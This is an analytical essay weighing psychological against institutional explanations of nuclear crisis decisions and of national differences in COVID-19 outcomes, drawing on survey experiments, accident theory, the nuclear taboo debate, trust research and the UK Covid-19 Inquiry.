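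Jones and Olken found a similar interaction for economic growth, where leaders had large effects only in autocracies. McDermott supports the argument with laboratory findings and historical examples, but does not compare the decisions of constrained and unconstrained rulers. The political scientist Jessica Weeks made that comparison in 2012 for military conflicts in general, and found that personalist rulers started more of them than civilian autocrats who answered to a party elite. Her result supports McDermott's argument, but it does not show whether personalist rulers started more conflicts because of their biases or because they were freer to pursue wars that they had good selfish reasons to want.

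Dividing nuclear powers into constrained democracies and unconstrained autocracies is also misleading, because the relevant constraints are those on the particular decision. An American president needs Congress to pass a budget but can order a nuclear launch alone. A president can also avoid advisers who disagree. McDermott describes how Jimmy Carter, frustrated by his secretary of state's opposition to a hostage rescue in Iran, held the decisive meetings when the secretary could not attend.

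### Three options instead of two

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024 about a choice a president might face. The sample had nearly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Participants read a fictional news article in which Iran attacks the United States after American sanctions, starting a ground war that the United States will eventually win. They could choose to continue the ground war or end it sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had devised the scenario to resemble President Truman's dilemma over Japan in 1945.

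Slovic and colleagues varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued, and whether the nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. When the article mentioned political opposition to the war but no troop deaths, 13.8% supported the strike that would kill 100,000. Support was above 20% at 100 projected troop deaths and reached 50% at 40,000. For the strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

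Part of this increase may reflect people's values rather than a bias. Someone who cares much more about American soldiers than about Iranian civilians is not making an error of reasoning, even if her values are morally objectionable. Another version, in which the bomb would cut troop deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, gives better evidence of inconsistency. Fewer people supported this bombing than one that would cut troop deaths from 8,000 to zero, although each would save 8,000 soldiers.

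Slovic and colleagues also scored participants' *punitiveness* using eight questions on topics such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely to support a strike as the least punitive third. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats supported the smaller strike, but among highly punitive people the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%. The researchers conclude that the difference between the parties is better understood as psychological than as political. This conclusion is premature because the eight questions also cover gun control, abortion, the southern border and Confederate monuments, on which the parties have well-known positions. Comparing Republicans and Democrats with the same score therefore removes much of the political difference along with the psychological one.

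A second question produced the most revealing result. Each participant had first chosen between the ground war and one of the bombs. They were later told that the military was considering two targets, and chose again among the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 people and a strike that would kill 2 million.

| Strike in the first question | Supported a nuclear strike at first | Supported either strike with both on offer |
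|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Adding the less deadly strike therefore raised support for nuclear use from 27.6% to 40.0%, while adding the deadlier one made almost no difference. In the group whose support rose, 169 people switched from the ground war to the less deadly strike, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain".

Some of the rise would have happened without any bias. A person who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million has a consistent view, but she could not express it when answering the first question. In the other group, 31.6% supported the smaller strike when it was the only one on offer, so consistent views would account for about 4 of the 12.4 points. The other 8 or so apparently arose because people who started with 2 million deaths judged 100,000 against that number. When they answered the second question,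 both groups had the same three options and the same information, and they differed only in which strike they had considered first, which the researchers had assigned at random.

Explaining this result takes both approaches. In a real crisis, military planners have drawn up most of the president's options in advance, and officers and advisers decide which to present and in what order. Their choices depend on doctrine, on the weapons the armed forces have bought and on what each service wants to do. A psychologist who knew nothing about this process could not predict which comparison a president will face. But the list has this effect only because people judge a number of deaths by the numbers next to it, so a researcher who studied the planners and assumed that presidents choose rationally would expect the order to make no difference.

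Slovic and colleagues recognise that advisers could exploit this, deliberately or not. They recommend that lists of nuclear options always include a genuine non-nuclear one. This is sensible but probably not enough, since support rose in their survey even though the ground war was always available. As with all such surveys, it is uncertain whether a president would respond like the participants.

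### Models of a government

Political scientists who study where the options come from still rely on Allison's (1968) *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy considered an air strike and an invasion, but chose a naval blockade. After thirteen days, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Allison used three different models of a government to explain why Kennedy chose the blockade.

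The first model treats the government as a rational actor, which chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest, less dangerous than an air strike, and left the next move to Khrushchev. The second model treats the government as a group of large organisations that follow routines. Kennedy could choose only among operations that the armed forces knew how to carry out. The Air Force would not promise that a limited strike would destroy every missile, and its existing plans were for a much larger attack. The third model explains the decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and views of the problem. Kennedy's brother Robert and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to favour the blockade, and the president trusted them more than he trusted the generals.

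Allison's second and third models are clear alternatives to a psychology-centred approach, because they explain how a bad decision could result even if every official reasoned well. But they are hard to test, because a researcher can find some routine and some argument between officials behind almost any decision. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose many of the people they bargain with, so the outcome still depends on the president's values. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". The historian Barton Bernstein was harsher, contending in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the crisis.

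### War by accident

Organisations could also start a nuclear war that no leader had chosen. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and *tightly coupled*. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. Such a system will eventually fail even if all its operators are careful and competent.

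Supporters of *high-reliability theory* are more optimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few disasters. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises their advice to managers, which is to install backup systems, let the people closest to a danger respond to it, build a strong safety culture, keep training and learn from near-accidents. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson doubt that these findings apply widely to complex, high-risk systems.

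In *The limits of safety*, Sagan tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons, which seemed to favour the optimists because there had been no accidental detonation or war. He found many dangerous incidents that the official histories had left out. One night during the missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

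In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on the same research, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations cannot become as safe as the optimists hope. They are complex, so adding safety devices often creates hidden ways for several devices to fail together. They are tightly coupled, so failures spread quickly. Their members also have their own interests, which limits how much the organisations learn from near-accidents. For example, a commander who reports one may damage his career.

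It is easy to underestimate how much a shared cause of failure raises the risk that two safety devices will fail together. Suppose each device fails once in 1,000 uses. Engineers who assume the failures are independent will expect both devices to fail together once in a million uses. But if just 1% of the first device's failures have a cause that also disables the second, such as the loss of a shared power supply, both will fail about 11 times in a million.

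Sagan's evidence favours Perrow but does not settle the matter. An optimist can argue that somebody or something stopped every false alarm, which is what backup systems are for, while Sagan sees luck in many of the same cases. The absence of an accidental war is also weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of one were 1% a year, the world would have had a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without it.

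Neither theory is about biased leaders, and giving presidents better information would not have fixed the faulty wiring at Volk Field. The organisation creates the situation and decides who is present, but the outcome sometimes depends on one person's judgment, and the incidents often ended because someone used common sense.

### The nuclear taboo

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how people should behave. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm against nuclear use, as well as fear of retaliation, has restrained American leaders since 1945. Her best cases are the wars in Korea and Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, because the United States was fighting countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the records she found officials who regarded nuclear use as wrong, and others who resented that so many people did. In 1953,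 for example, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to remove the taboo, which evidently constrained him even though he did not share it.

Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino challenged this account in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans how to destroy a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. About a fifth of participants preferred nuclear missiles when these were as likely to succeed as conventional ones, and about half did when they were twice as likely to succeed. A better success rate should not have swayed people who regarded nuclear use as unthinkable. Slovic and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the rise in support for nuclear use as more troops are at risk.

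These experiments are strong evidence against a taboo, if that means an absolute prohibition that most Americans feel. They are weaker evidence against Tannenwald's explanation, which is mainly about officials. A survey participant who chooses the bomb does not face angry allies, resignations or being remembered, like Truman, for using it. Dulles did have to consider such consequences, and a survey of his private preferences would have missed the norm that restrained him. The experiments do weaken one part of her account, the claim that leaders hold back because the public would be outraged. If half the public would support a strike to save 40,000 soldiers, a president may expect less outrage than Tannenwald supposes.

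The same evidence shows no sign that the taboo is fading. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests that it may be, but wrongly reports that the smaller strike was the most common choice in the Iran survey. About 70% of all preferences were for continuing the ground war. In Sagan and Valentino's original 2015 study, just over half of participants preferred the smaller strike when 20,000 troops were at risk. Slovic and colleagues found only 50% support at 40,000. The samples differ too much to prove that the taboo has grown stronger.

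### Can psychology improve nuclear strategy?

Harrington and Downer argue in *Homo Atomicus* that adding people's biases to models of deterrence mostly will not work, even though behavioural economists have improved economic models this way. They first identify four justifications for assuming that actors are rational when people are so often irrational.

The first is that a model may show what people ought to do, not what they do. Harrington and Downer accept that nuclear strategists use models this way, but think psychology cannot improve such a model, because people's mistakes do not change the right answer.

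A second justification is that people behave rationally when the stakes are high, the problem is clear and they have good advice. Strategists also rely on this. Waltz, for example, asked how leaders could miscalculate when only an idiot could fail to understand what nuclear weapons do. If he is right, leaders make few careless errors in nuclear decisions for psychologists to correct.

Thirdly, competition may remove irrational actors, as badly run firms go bankrupt in a market, but nuclear war is too final for this kind of selection to work. A theory of selection does not need psychology anyway, since biologists use selection to explain the behaviour of fish without supposing that fish deliberate.

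The last justification is that individual errors cancel out, so that people are rational on average. Psychology has been very useful to economists here because it shows that many people make the same mistakes, which do not cancel out. But nuclear strategists cannot assume that only averages matter, since a single decision could end civilisation.

| Reason to assume rational actors | Does nuclear strategy rely on it? | Can psychology improve the model? |
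|---|---|---|
| The model shows what people should do | Yes | No |
| High stakes and good advice make people rational | Yes | No |
| Competition removes irrational actors | No | No |
| Individual errors cancel out | No | Yes |

No row has a "yes" for both questions, so Harrington and Downer conclude that research on biases should be of little use in strategic models.

The first two rows are doubtful. Unlike mistakes in arithmetic, a rival's mistakes in strategy can change the right answer. In the conquest example, a 50% chance of retaliation is enough to deter a rational government. If the government perceives 50% as 30%, the same advice leads to war, and a strategist who knew about the error would recommend a clearer threat or a concession. Harrington and Downer concede only that psychology might show where people most need guidance.

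The second row assumes that nuclear decisions are calm and well advised. That may be true of a two-year defence review, but it is much less true of a president who has minutes to respond to a warning, or a ruler surrounded by loyalists. Harrington and Downer themselves mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The high stakes gave him a reason to think carefully, but he had little time and contradictory information.

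Their point about averages is stronger. If 40% of people choose a nuclear strike under one procedure and 32% under another, we still can't predict what a particular president will do. But somebody has to choose the procedure before knowing who will be president or what the crisis will be, and a difference in probability is useful for that choice, just as an insurer can set a premium without knowing which house will burn. Psychology may therefore be more helpful for designing the process than for predicting the decision.

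Harrington and Downer also object that applying findings about individuals to states is a *category mistake*, which means giving something a property it cannot have. They borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. A state likewise consists of people, but it has no brain, so it cannot have a bias that depends on one. Powell and Stein had raised the same difficulty as a problem of aggregation. Harrington and Downer add that rationality is easier to attribute to a state because it is an assumption, not a finding about brains. That does not make the assumption more likely to be true.

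The objection is sound for decisions that many people make together, such as how many missiles to build over twenty years, but not when one person decides for the state. If an American president orders a launch, a psychologist who attributes a bias to the president is attributing it to a human being. Harrington and Downer partly concede this when they write that civilisation may depend on "a single decision by a single actor". The president still depends on institutions for the options, the warning and the authority to launch, so psychology explains only part of even this decision. Daniel Post, one of Slovic's co-authors and a former nuclear strike adviser, told NTI that there is little benefit in giving the president sole authority when time is not critical. If Congress required consultation in such cases, the decision would no longer be one person's, and psychologists would again risk making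 the category mistake.

Harrington and Downer say neither of their critiques is definitive. They suggest studying how a bureaucracy's incentives interact with its members' biases, for example when an officer decides whether to pass on a warning. This is close to what Sagan did, and to what the Iran survey implies about lists of options.

### The missile crisis again

Rational deterrence theory best explains how the missile crisis ended. Allison (1969) writes that a war could have killed 100 million Americans and more than 100 million Russians, so both leaders had an overwhelming reason to compromise. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The theory is less reassuring about how close they came to war. Kennedy put the probability of disaster "between 1 out of 3 and even", though Jervis thinks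 he meant armed conflict, not nuclear war.

It is harder to explain with deterrence theory why Khrushchev sent the missiles when the United States had far more nuclear weapons and was likely to object. Misperception is part of the explanation. Jervis writes that the Americans were surprised partly because they assumed the Soviet leaders understood that missiles in Cuba were unacceptable. Timing also contributed, because Kennedy gave his clearest public warnings in September, when the missiles were already on their way. By then, even a threat that Khrushchev understood perfectly had to persuade him to reverse a decision, which is harder than preventing one.

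The organisational model best explains when the Americans discovered the missiles in Cuba. About ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the flight that found them, partly because the CIA and the Air Force disagreed about whose pilot should fly. Kennedy's beliefs and biases did not cause this delay, but it left him less time before the missiles were ready to fire.

No single account explains why Kennedy chose a blockade. On the first day he leaned towards an air strike, as did many of his advisers. Because they kept the discovery of the missiles in Cuba secret, they had almost a week to argue before he announced a decision. The Air Force's doubts about a limited strike and the bargaining among officials then pushed him towards the blockade. His own caution probably mattered too, since several senior officers heard the same arguments and still wanted to attack.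 The nuclear taboo explains little here. The main options were conventional, which is consistent with the taboo, but fear of Soviet retaliation would have ruled out a nuclear attack anyway. Korea and Vietnam are therefore better tests of the taboo.

None of the leaders fully controlled their forces. The US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation, which Jervis thinks probably helped to convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. The harassment also put the crew of the submarine B-59 under terrible pressure. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), three of its officers voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges were forcing them to the surface, and Vasili Arkhipov vetoed it. The story rests largely on later recollections, and historians disagree about how close the crew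 came to firing. If the story is right, preventing the launch took both Arkhipov's judgment and the rule that gave him a veto. Without the rule, he could only have pleaded with the captain, and a more aggressive officer in his place would not have used the veto.

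## What explains how differently countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic?

Nuclear crises are rare, but COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, so researchers can compare how different governments and populations dealt with much the same virus. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimates that by the end of September 2021 China had had about one infection per 1,000 people and Afghanistan 988. Death rates differed even between neighbours. Bulgaria lost more than four people in every 1,000, and Turkey's rate was less than half that.

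Some of this variation comes from the way epidemics grow. Suppose two countries each start with 1,000 infected people, who infect an average of 1.1 others each in the first country and 0.9 in the second. After twenty rounds of infection, the first country has about 6,700 new cases per round and the second about 120. An 18% difference in how often people pass on the virus, which a psychologist might call a small effect, has become a 55-fold difference in cases. A large difference in outcomes therefore need not have a large cause. A message, a law or a cold spring could each produce an 18% difference in transmission, so this arithmetic is not evidence for either approach.

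### Nineteen claims from April 2020

In April 2020, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and 41 other academics published a review of what social and behavioural research could contribute to the pandemic response. Several governments cited it when they drew up their policies. Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues (2023), in *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*, later checked 19 of the review's claims against 747 articles. They used two teams, one of 33 people who had written the 2020 review and one of 39 outsiders. Both teams found support for 16 claims, and judged the effect small for ten, medium for five and large for one. For two claims about persuasive messages, they found no effect. Nobody had tested the last claim, that "physical distancing" is a better phrase than "social distancing".

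These are six of the claims, with the best evidence the reviewers found for each:

| Claim | Best evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures that put freedom before security find it harder to coordinate | Many real-world studies | Medium |
| Political polarisation hampers the response | Repeated real-world studies | Medium |
| Health messages work better when they come from trusted sources | Repeated real-world studies | Medium |
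| People follow helpful norms when central members of their group set the example | Surveys and laboratory studies | Large |
| Messages about benefits to the recipient persuade people | Repeated real-world studies | None |
| Messages about protecting others persuade people | Real-world studies | None |

Sixteen out of 18 is a good score, but it slightly overstates how well the paper did. Many of the claims were cautious (one suggested that leaders "might try" to promote cooperation), and the reviewers' ratings did not depend on whether a study could separate cause from correlation. For 13 of the claims, researchers had run only surveys or limited laboratory studies.

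Among the claims in the table that did well, two of the best-tested concern culture and party politics, which sociologists and political scientists would regard as their own subjects. The two claims about the content of messages, which are much closer to ordinary psychology, failed when researchers measured what people did outside the laboratory. Ruggeri and colleagues recommend that in the next pandemic behavioural scientists also study structural factors, such as local law and access to health care. They suspect that hundreds of studies tested messages mainly because messages are easy to test online.

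Other psychologists had warned against haste at the time. In *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy*, IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues (2020) adapted for behavioural evidence a NASA scale that rates new technology from 1 to 9 by how close it is to working in space. At level 1, researchers define the problem with the people who will have to act on it. A systematic review of earlier studies reaches level 3, a pilot study level 6, and use in a real crisis level 9. They feared that colleagues were giving governments confident advice without saying how low it rated on this scale. They also complained that psychological studies often leave out the cultural, political and structural factors that determine whether a finding applies in a new setting.

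*On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, a reply by the head of a team that does behavioural research for governments, called the warning "undermining and unhelpful" because it gave officials an excuse to ignore such research. The objection has some merit, because a minister who must decide within days has to assume something about how people will behave, and if she ignores the research she will probably rely on her own assumptions.

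The psychologists' theories could also be wrong. In a sarcastic blog post, *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*, Collins (2023) recalls a newspaper column of 29 February 2020 by Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped to popularise nudging. Sunstein wrote that many people were more scared of the virus than they had reason to be. He attributed this to neglect of probability, citing an experiment in which 156 students faced electric shocks. Four weeks later he was arguing that one could not be too careful. Sunstein co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the review of it. Collins does not object to the 2020 paper, but points out that checking one sober article cannot vindicate everything behavioural scientists said that spring.

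### What went with fewer infections

None of the 19 claims was meant to explain why Bulgaria did worse than Turkey. The largest study of such differences, by Bollyky and colleagues, covers 177 countries and territories. It analyzed infections per person separately from the infection-fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who die. Infections per person depend on how well a country prevents spread, while the infection-fatality ratio depends more on who is infected and how doctors treat them.

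The researchers first adjusted for conditions that governments mostly cannot change. For infections, they adjusted for season, national income, population density, the share of people living below 100 metres, and the number of local bat species that carry related viruses (a rough guide to earlier immunity). For deaths among the infected, they adjusted for age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and several other factors. They then tested 28 features of health systems, governments and societies, one at a time. Testing that many features will produce some false positives, so they counted a result only if it would occur by chance less than 0.18% of the time (5% divided by 28).

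Scores for pandemic preparedness did not correlate with infection rates or with death rates among the infected, and neither did hospital beds or health spending. The best-known score, the Global Health Security Index, ranked the United States first in the world and the United Kingdom second in 2019. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but kept both rates low. Infection rates were lower where people trusted the government and each other, and where there was less corruption. None of these three factors correlated with death rates among the infected. A country's age profile alone accounted for 47% of the variation in those death rates, the largest share for any single factor in the study, though neither side of the dispute was arguing about age.

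| Share of the variation in infections per person | |
|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 16.5% |
| Trust in government | 7.4% |
| Living below 100 metres | 5.4% |
| National income | 4.2% |
| Season, density and bats together | 6.0% |
| Unexplained | 60.6% |

These shares of variance describe one set of countries over one period. They also assume that the two kinds of trust are independent of each other and of everything else in the table, which is clearly untrue. If people who trust their neighbours also tend to trust the state, the two shares overlap and the unexplained share is even larger.

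Testing features one at a time has a similar drawback. Trust, equality and honest government tend to occur together, so each can get credit for the effects of the others. Adjusting for income may also hide the effect of institutions, if some countries are rich because they have long been well governed. The model also has no interactions, so it can't show whether the effect of one feature depends on another. A good laboratory network may save many lives, but only if the government acts on its results, and averaging over all governments could hide that benefit. Bollyky and colleagues suspect something like this, since they write that the preparedness scores take no account of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. They also point out that the scores' designers built them to find gaps, not to predict results.

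The date of the comparison matters too. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) covered only the United Kingdom and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores had *more* deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with fewer deaths. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance, which means that preparedness statistically accounted for 27% of the differences in deaths early on and 30% by July 2021, though in opposite directions. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the first wave struck well-connected western Europe and largely spared the east, which suffered badly the following winter.

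### Is trust a fact about people or about governments?

Of the factors that governments might influence, trust best accounted for the differences between countries, and both psychology and social science claim it. A psychologist can say that trust is a belief, which researchers measure by asking individuals whether most people can be trusted, while a political scientist can say that this belief is mostly a sensible response to how officials and neighbours behave. Bollyky and colleagues report that low trust in other people is closely associated with inequality and corruption, and suggest that people who face a society stacked against them are naturally slower to trust.

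One way to separate the two explanations is to study people who change institutions but keep their upbringing. Peter Thisted Dinesen did this in 2013 with immigrants in Europe. They trusted others more if they had moved to a country with little corruption, and also if they had come from a country where trust was high. Both views are therefore partly right, though migrants are not a random sample of either country's population.

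Trust can also change much faster than either account suggests. In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, had driven across England during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues were surveying some 40,000 people at the time. Confidence in the government fell within days in England, but there was no such drop in Scotland and Wales, where people were asked about their own governments. People in England lost confidence because of Cummings's conduct and the prime minister's decision to keep him, not because the English character or the British constitution had changed.

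Trust is one of the beliefs at the bottom left of Coleman's diagram. Institutions and events shape it from above, and it affects what people do, so a political scientist and a psychologist can study different arrows without contradicting each other. They disagree about remedies. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that the world might have had 13% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, and 40% fewer if they had trusted other people at least as much, assuming that trust is the cause. They recommend better communication and work with local communities, and cite the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, where pastors, imams and youth leaders went from house to house looking for cases. That may well help during an outbreak, but a campaign to make people trust a corrupt ministry could do harm, because their distrust protects them.

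It is unclear why countries with more trust had fewer infections. In richer countries, trust was associated with higher vaccination rates, but it was already associated with fewer infections in the first ten months, before there were vaccines. Trusting people might have stayed at home more when asked, but Bollyky and colleagues found that only low corruption, not trust, was linked to reduced movement in mobile-phone data. Trusting people may have complied in ways that phones do not record, such as isolating when ill, or trust may partly reflect something else that lowers infections.

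Findings about countries also may not apply to individuals. A distrustful person in a trusting country may be safer than a trusting person in a distrustful one, because the people around them isolate when ill. National trust could therefore matter a great deal even if a person's own trust did not affect their risk.

Case studies suggest that the distrust was about the state's right to direct its citizens. In 2021 Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, and an international team published a comparison of sixteen countries, describing three patterns they called control (as in Taiwan), consensus (Germany) and chaos (the United States). Where people already disputed the state's authority, they also fought over masks and closures. The team rejected the idea that people who refuse public-health advice are simply ignorant of science. Their account of American politics is persuasive,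 but they sorted the countries after seeing how the first year had gone, and one can nearly always find old political quarrels in a country that did badly.

### Tight and loose cultures

The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a culture *tight* if it has strong norms and punishes people who break them, and *loose* if its norms are weaker and it tolerates deviance. *Quantitative relationships between national cultures and the increase in cases* describes how she and her colleagues built an index of tightness from a survey of nearly 7,000 people in 33 countries. Societies that had suffered more threats, natural or man-made, tended to be tighter. In 2021 her team compared 57 countries and estimated that, after adjusting for wealth, inequality, age and other differences, very loose countries had about five times as many cases per person by October 2020 as very tight ones, and nearly nine times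 as many deaths.

These effects are huge, but part of the first one may be an artefact. *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity* reports that tight countries also did less testing, and a country that tests less finds fewer cases. The study found the same pattern for deaths, which is harder to attribute to low testing, although doctors who do not test will also miss some deaths. Countries high in *uncertainty avoidance*, a culture's dislike of ambiguous situations, had more cases and more deaths, even though one might expect them to be careful. With enough cultural scales to choose from, some will fit, and researchers may remember those.

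The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale and General Tightness–Looseness Scale* suggests that epidemics may tighten cultures, as other threats seem to. A country that had a bad epidemic twenty years ago may have both stricter norms and better laboratories because of it. Neighbouring countries also share history, religion, trade and climate, so a sample of 57 countries contains considerably fewer than 57 independent observations.

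Comparing two similar countries avoids some of these problems. Japan and Germany have roughly similar incomes, and Japan's population is older. By the end of August 2021, Japan had recorded about 16,000 deaths and Germany 93,000, according to *Social Norms and Preventive Behaviors in Japan and Germany*. Germany's death rate per person was nearly nine times Japan's. Japan had fewer and milder legal restrictions, so stricter laws can't explain its lower death rate. Social norms could well explain the difference, since many Japanese wore masks without being ordered to. But Japan also had local health centres that traced clusters of infection to their source, and comparing two countries can't show which mattered more.

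Culture may also affect how governments respond. *The Social Lives of Infectious Diseases* suggests that governments in individualistic societies might be slower to impose compulsory measures. This may be because ministers and advisers are unsure how much the public will tolerate, a question that was debated publicly in Britain.

### Would the British tire of restrictions?

On 9 March 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told a press conference that if the government acted too early, people would get fatigued and find the measures hard to sustain. Commentators used the term *behavioural fatigue* for this supposed danger that the public would run out of patience by the time the epidemic peaked. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence, and members of SPI-B, the government's panel on behaviour, said the idea had not come from them.

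The psychologists John Drury, Stephen Reicher and Clifford Stott criticized the thinking behind it later that year. They argued that officials habitually see the public as fragile and liable to panic or lose discipline, whereas research on fires, sinking ships and earthquakes shows that people in emergencies more often react too little than too much, and commonly help strangers. Many die because exits are locked, warnings come late or managers make mistakes. They wrote that blaming the victims' psychology distracts from those causes and from the people responsible for them.

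The British evidence mostly supports them. When the lockdown came on 23 March, the great majority of people kept to it for months. The rule they broke most was to isolate when ill. Louise Smith and colleagues found that fewer than half of those with symptoms isolated fully, and that people with money troubles, young children or jobs they could not do from home were less likely to. Statutory sick pay was £95.85 a week, and going to work ill to pay the rent is not evidence of fatigue.

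Still, something like fatigue does exist. Anna Petherick and colleagues followed survey answers in 14 countries from March to December 2020 and found that people kept less distance as the months passed, though more of them wore masks. Compliance did fall, then, for the more demanding measures. But infections were growing so fast in March that the only question that mattered was whether starting restrictions two weeks sooner would make compliance fall before the peak, and nobody had shown that it would.

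Drury, Reicher and Stott are psychologists, and their alternative is also psychological. They argue that people cooperate in a crisis because they come to see themselves as one group. The dispute was therefore between two theories of how the public behaves, one from research and one from common sense. The common-sense theory had an advantage because the people making decisions already held it.

### Groupthink

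The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an official investigation chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, gave another psychological explanation. Its first report, published in July 2024 and covering the years before 2020, found that *groupthink* had often undermined the scientific advice. But it mostly blamed structures. The country had planned for the wrong disease, influenza, under a strategy dating from 2011. Responsibility was spread across a complicated system of committees, and officials never acted on many of the lessons from a 2016 exercise.

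The psychologist Irving Janis made the word "groupthink" famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. They keep doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and take silence for consent. Janis thought this most likely when the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who makes his preference known, and is under stress. His main example was the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when Kennedy's advisers approved a hopeless invasion of Cuba by exiles. He contrasted it with the Cuban missile crisis eighteen months later, when mostly the same men debated properly, partly because Kennedy sometimes stayed away so that they would speak freely.

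Critics have found several faults with Janis's theory of groupthink. Janis chose fiascos and then looked for bad discussion, but luck also affects outcomes, so a careful group may fail and a careless one may succeed. Laboratory experiments have not reliably shown that close-knit groups decide worse. Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated historical cases in 1992 and found that faulty procedures and organisation predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but a group's cohesion did not. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the records on the Bay of Pigs and argued that Kennedy had been thinking about domestic politics, where calling off the invasion would have made him look weak. If Tetlock and Kramer are right, the bad decisions that Janis attributed to groupthink come mainly from institutions and political incentives.

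In Britain's case, groupthink could mean at least two different failures. Advisers may privately doubt the plan and say nothing, or they may have no doubts because they all trained in the same field. Expert advice in 2020 came through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which the BBC describes as dominated by infectious disease specialists, with no formal way of weighing harm to education or mental health. That looks more like the second failure. A devil's advocate can bring out doubts that advisers already have, but fixing the second failure requires different people. The inquiry's later recommendations include recruiting SAGE's experts openly, as Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) notes. In Kertzer's experiments, diverse groups were as biased as uniform ones, which is a reason not to expect too much from this. But the members of those diverse groups differed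 in background and had the same information, whereas an economist on SAGE would know things that a virologist does not.

Downing Street fits Janis's theory even worse, because people there had hardly any harmony to protect by suppressing their doubts. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, sums up the inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, as describing a toxic and chaotic culture that made decisions harder than they had to be. In the passage quoted by Radio Royal's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat*, "the loudest voices prevailed" and colleagues, particularly women, were often ignored.

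### Four governments and one prime minister

In its second report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged the response "too little, too late". The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of the acts and omissions of the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimated that delay in the spring of 2020 led to about 23,000 deaths by 1 July, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025).

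Boris Johnson's temperament is a weak explanation of the UK's early delay, although much of the press coverage focused on individuals. The Independent's *Johnson and Cummings oversaw ‘toxic and chaotic’ Downing Street* (2025) lists the prime minister's excessive optimism, his "oscillation" over lockdowns and the destabilising influence of his adviser Dominic Cummings. But all four UK governments, whose leaders had little in common, failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020 (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). Nicola Sturgeon in Edinburgh and Mark Drakeford in Cardiff were not known for excessive optimism, and neither employed Cummings.

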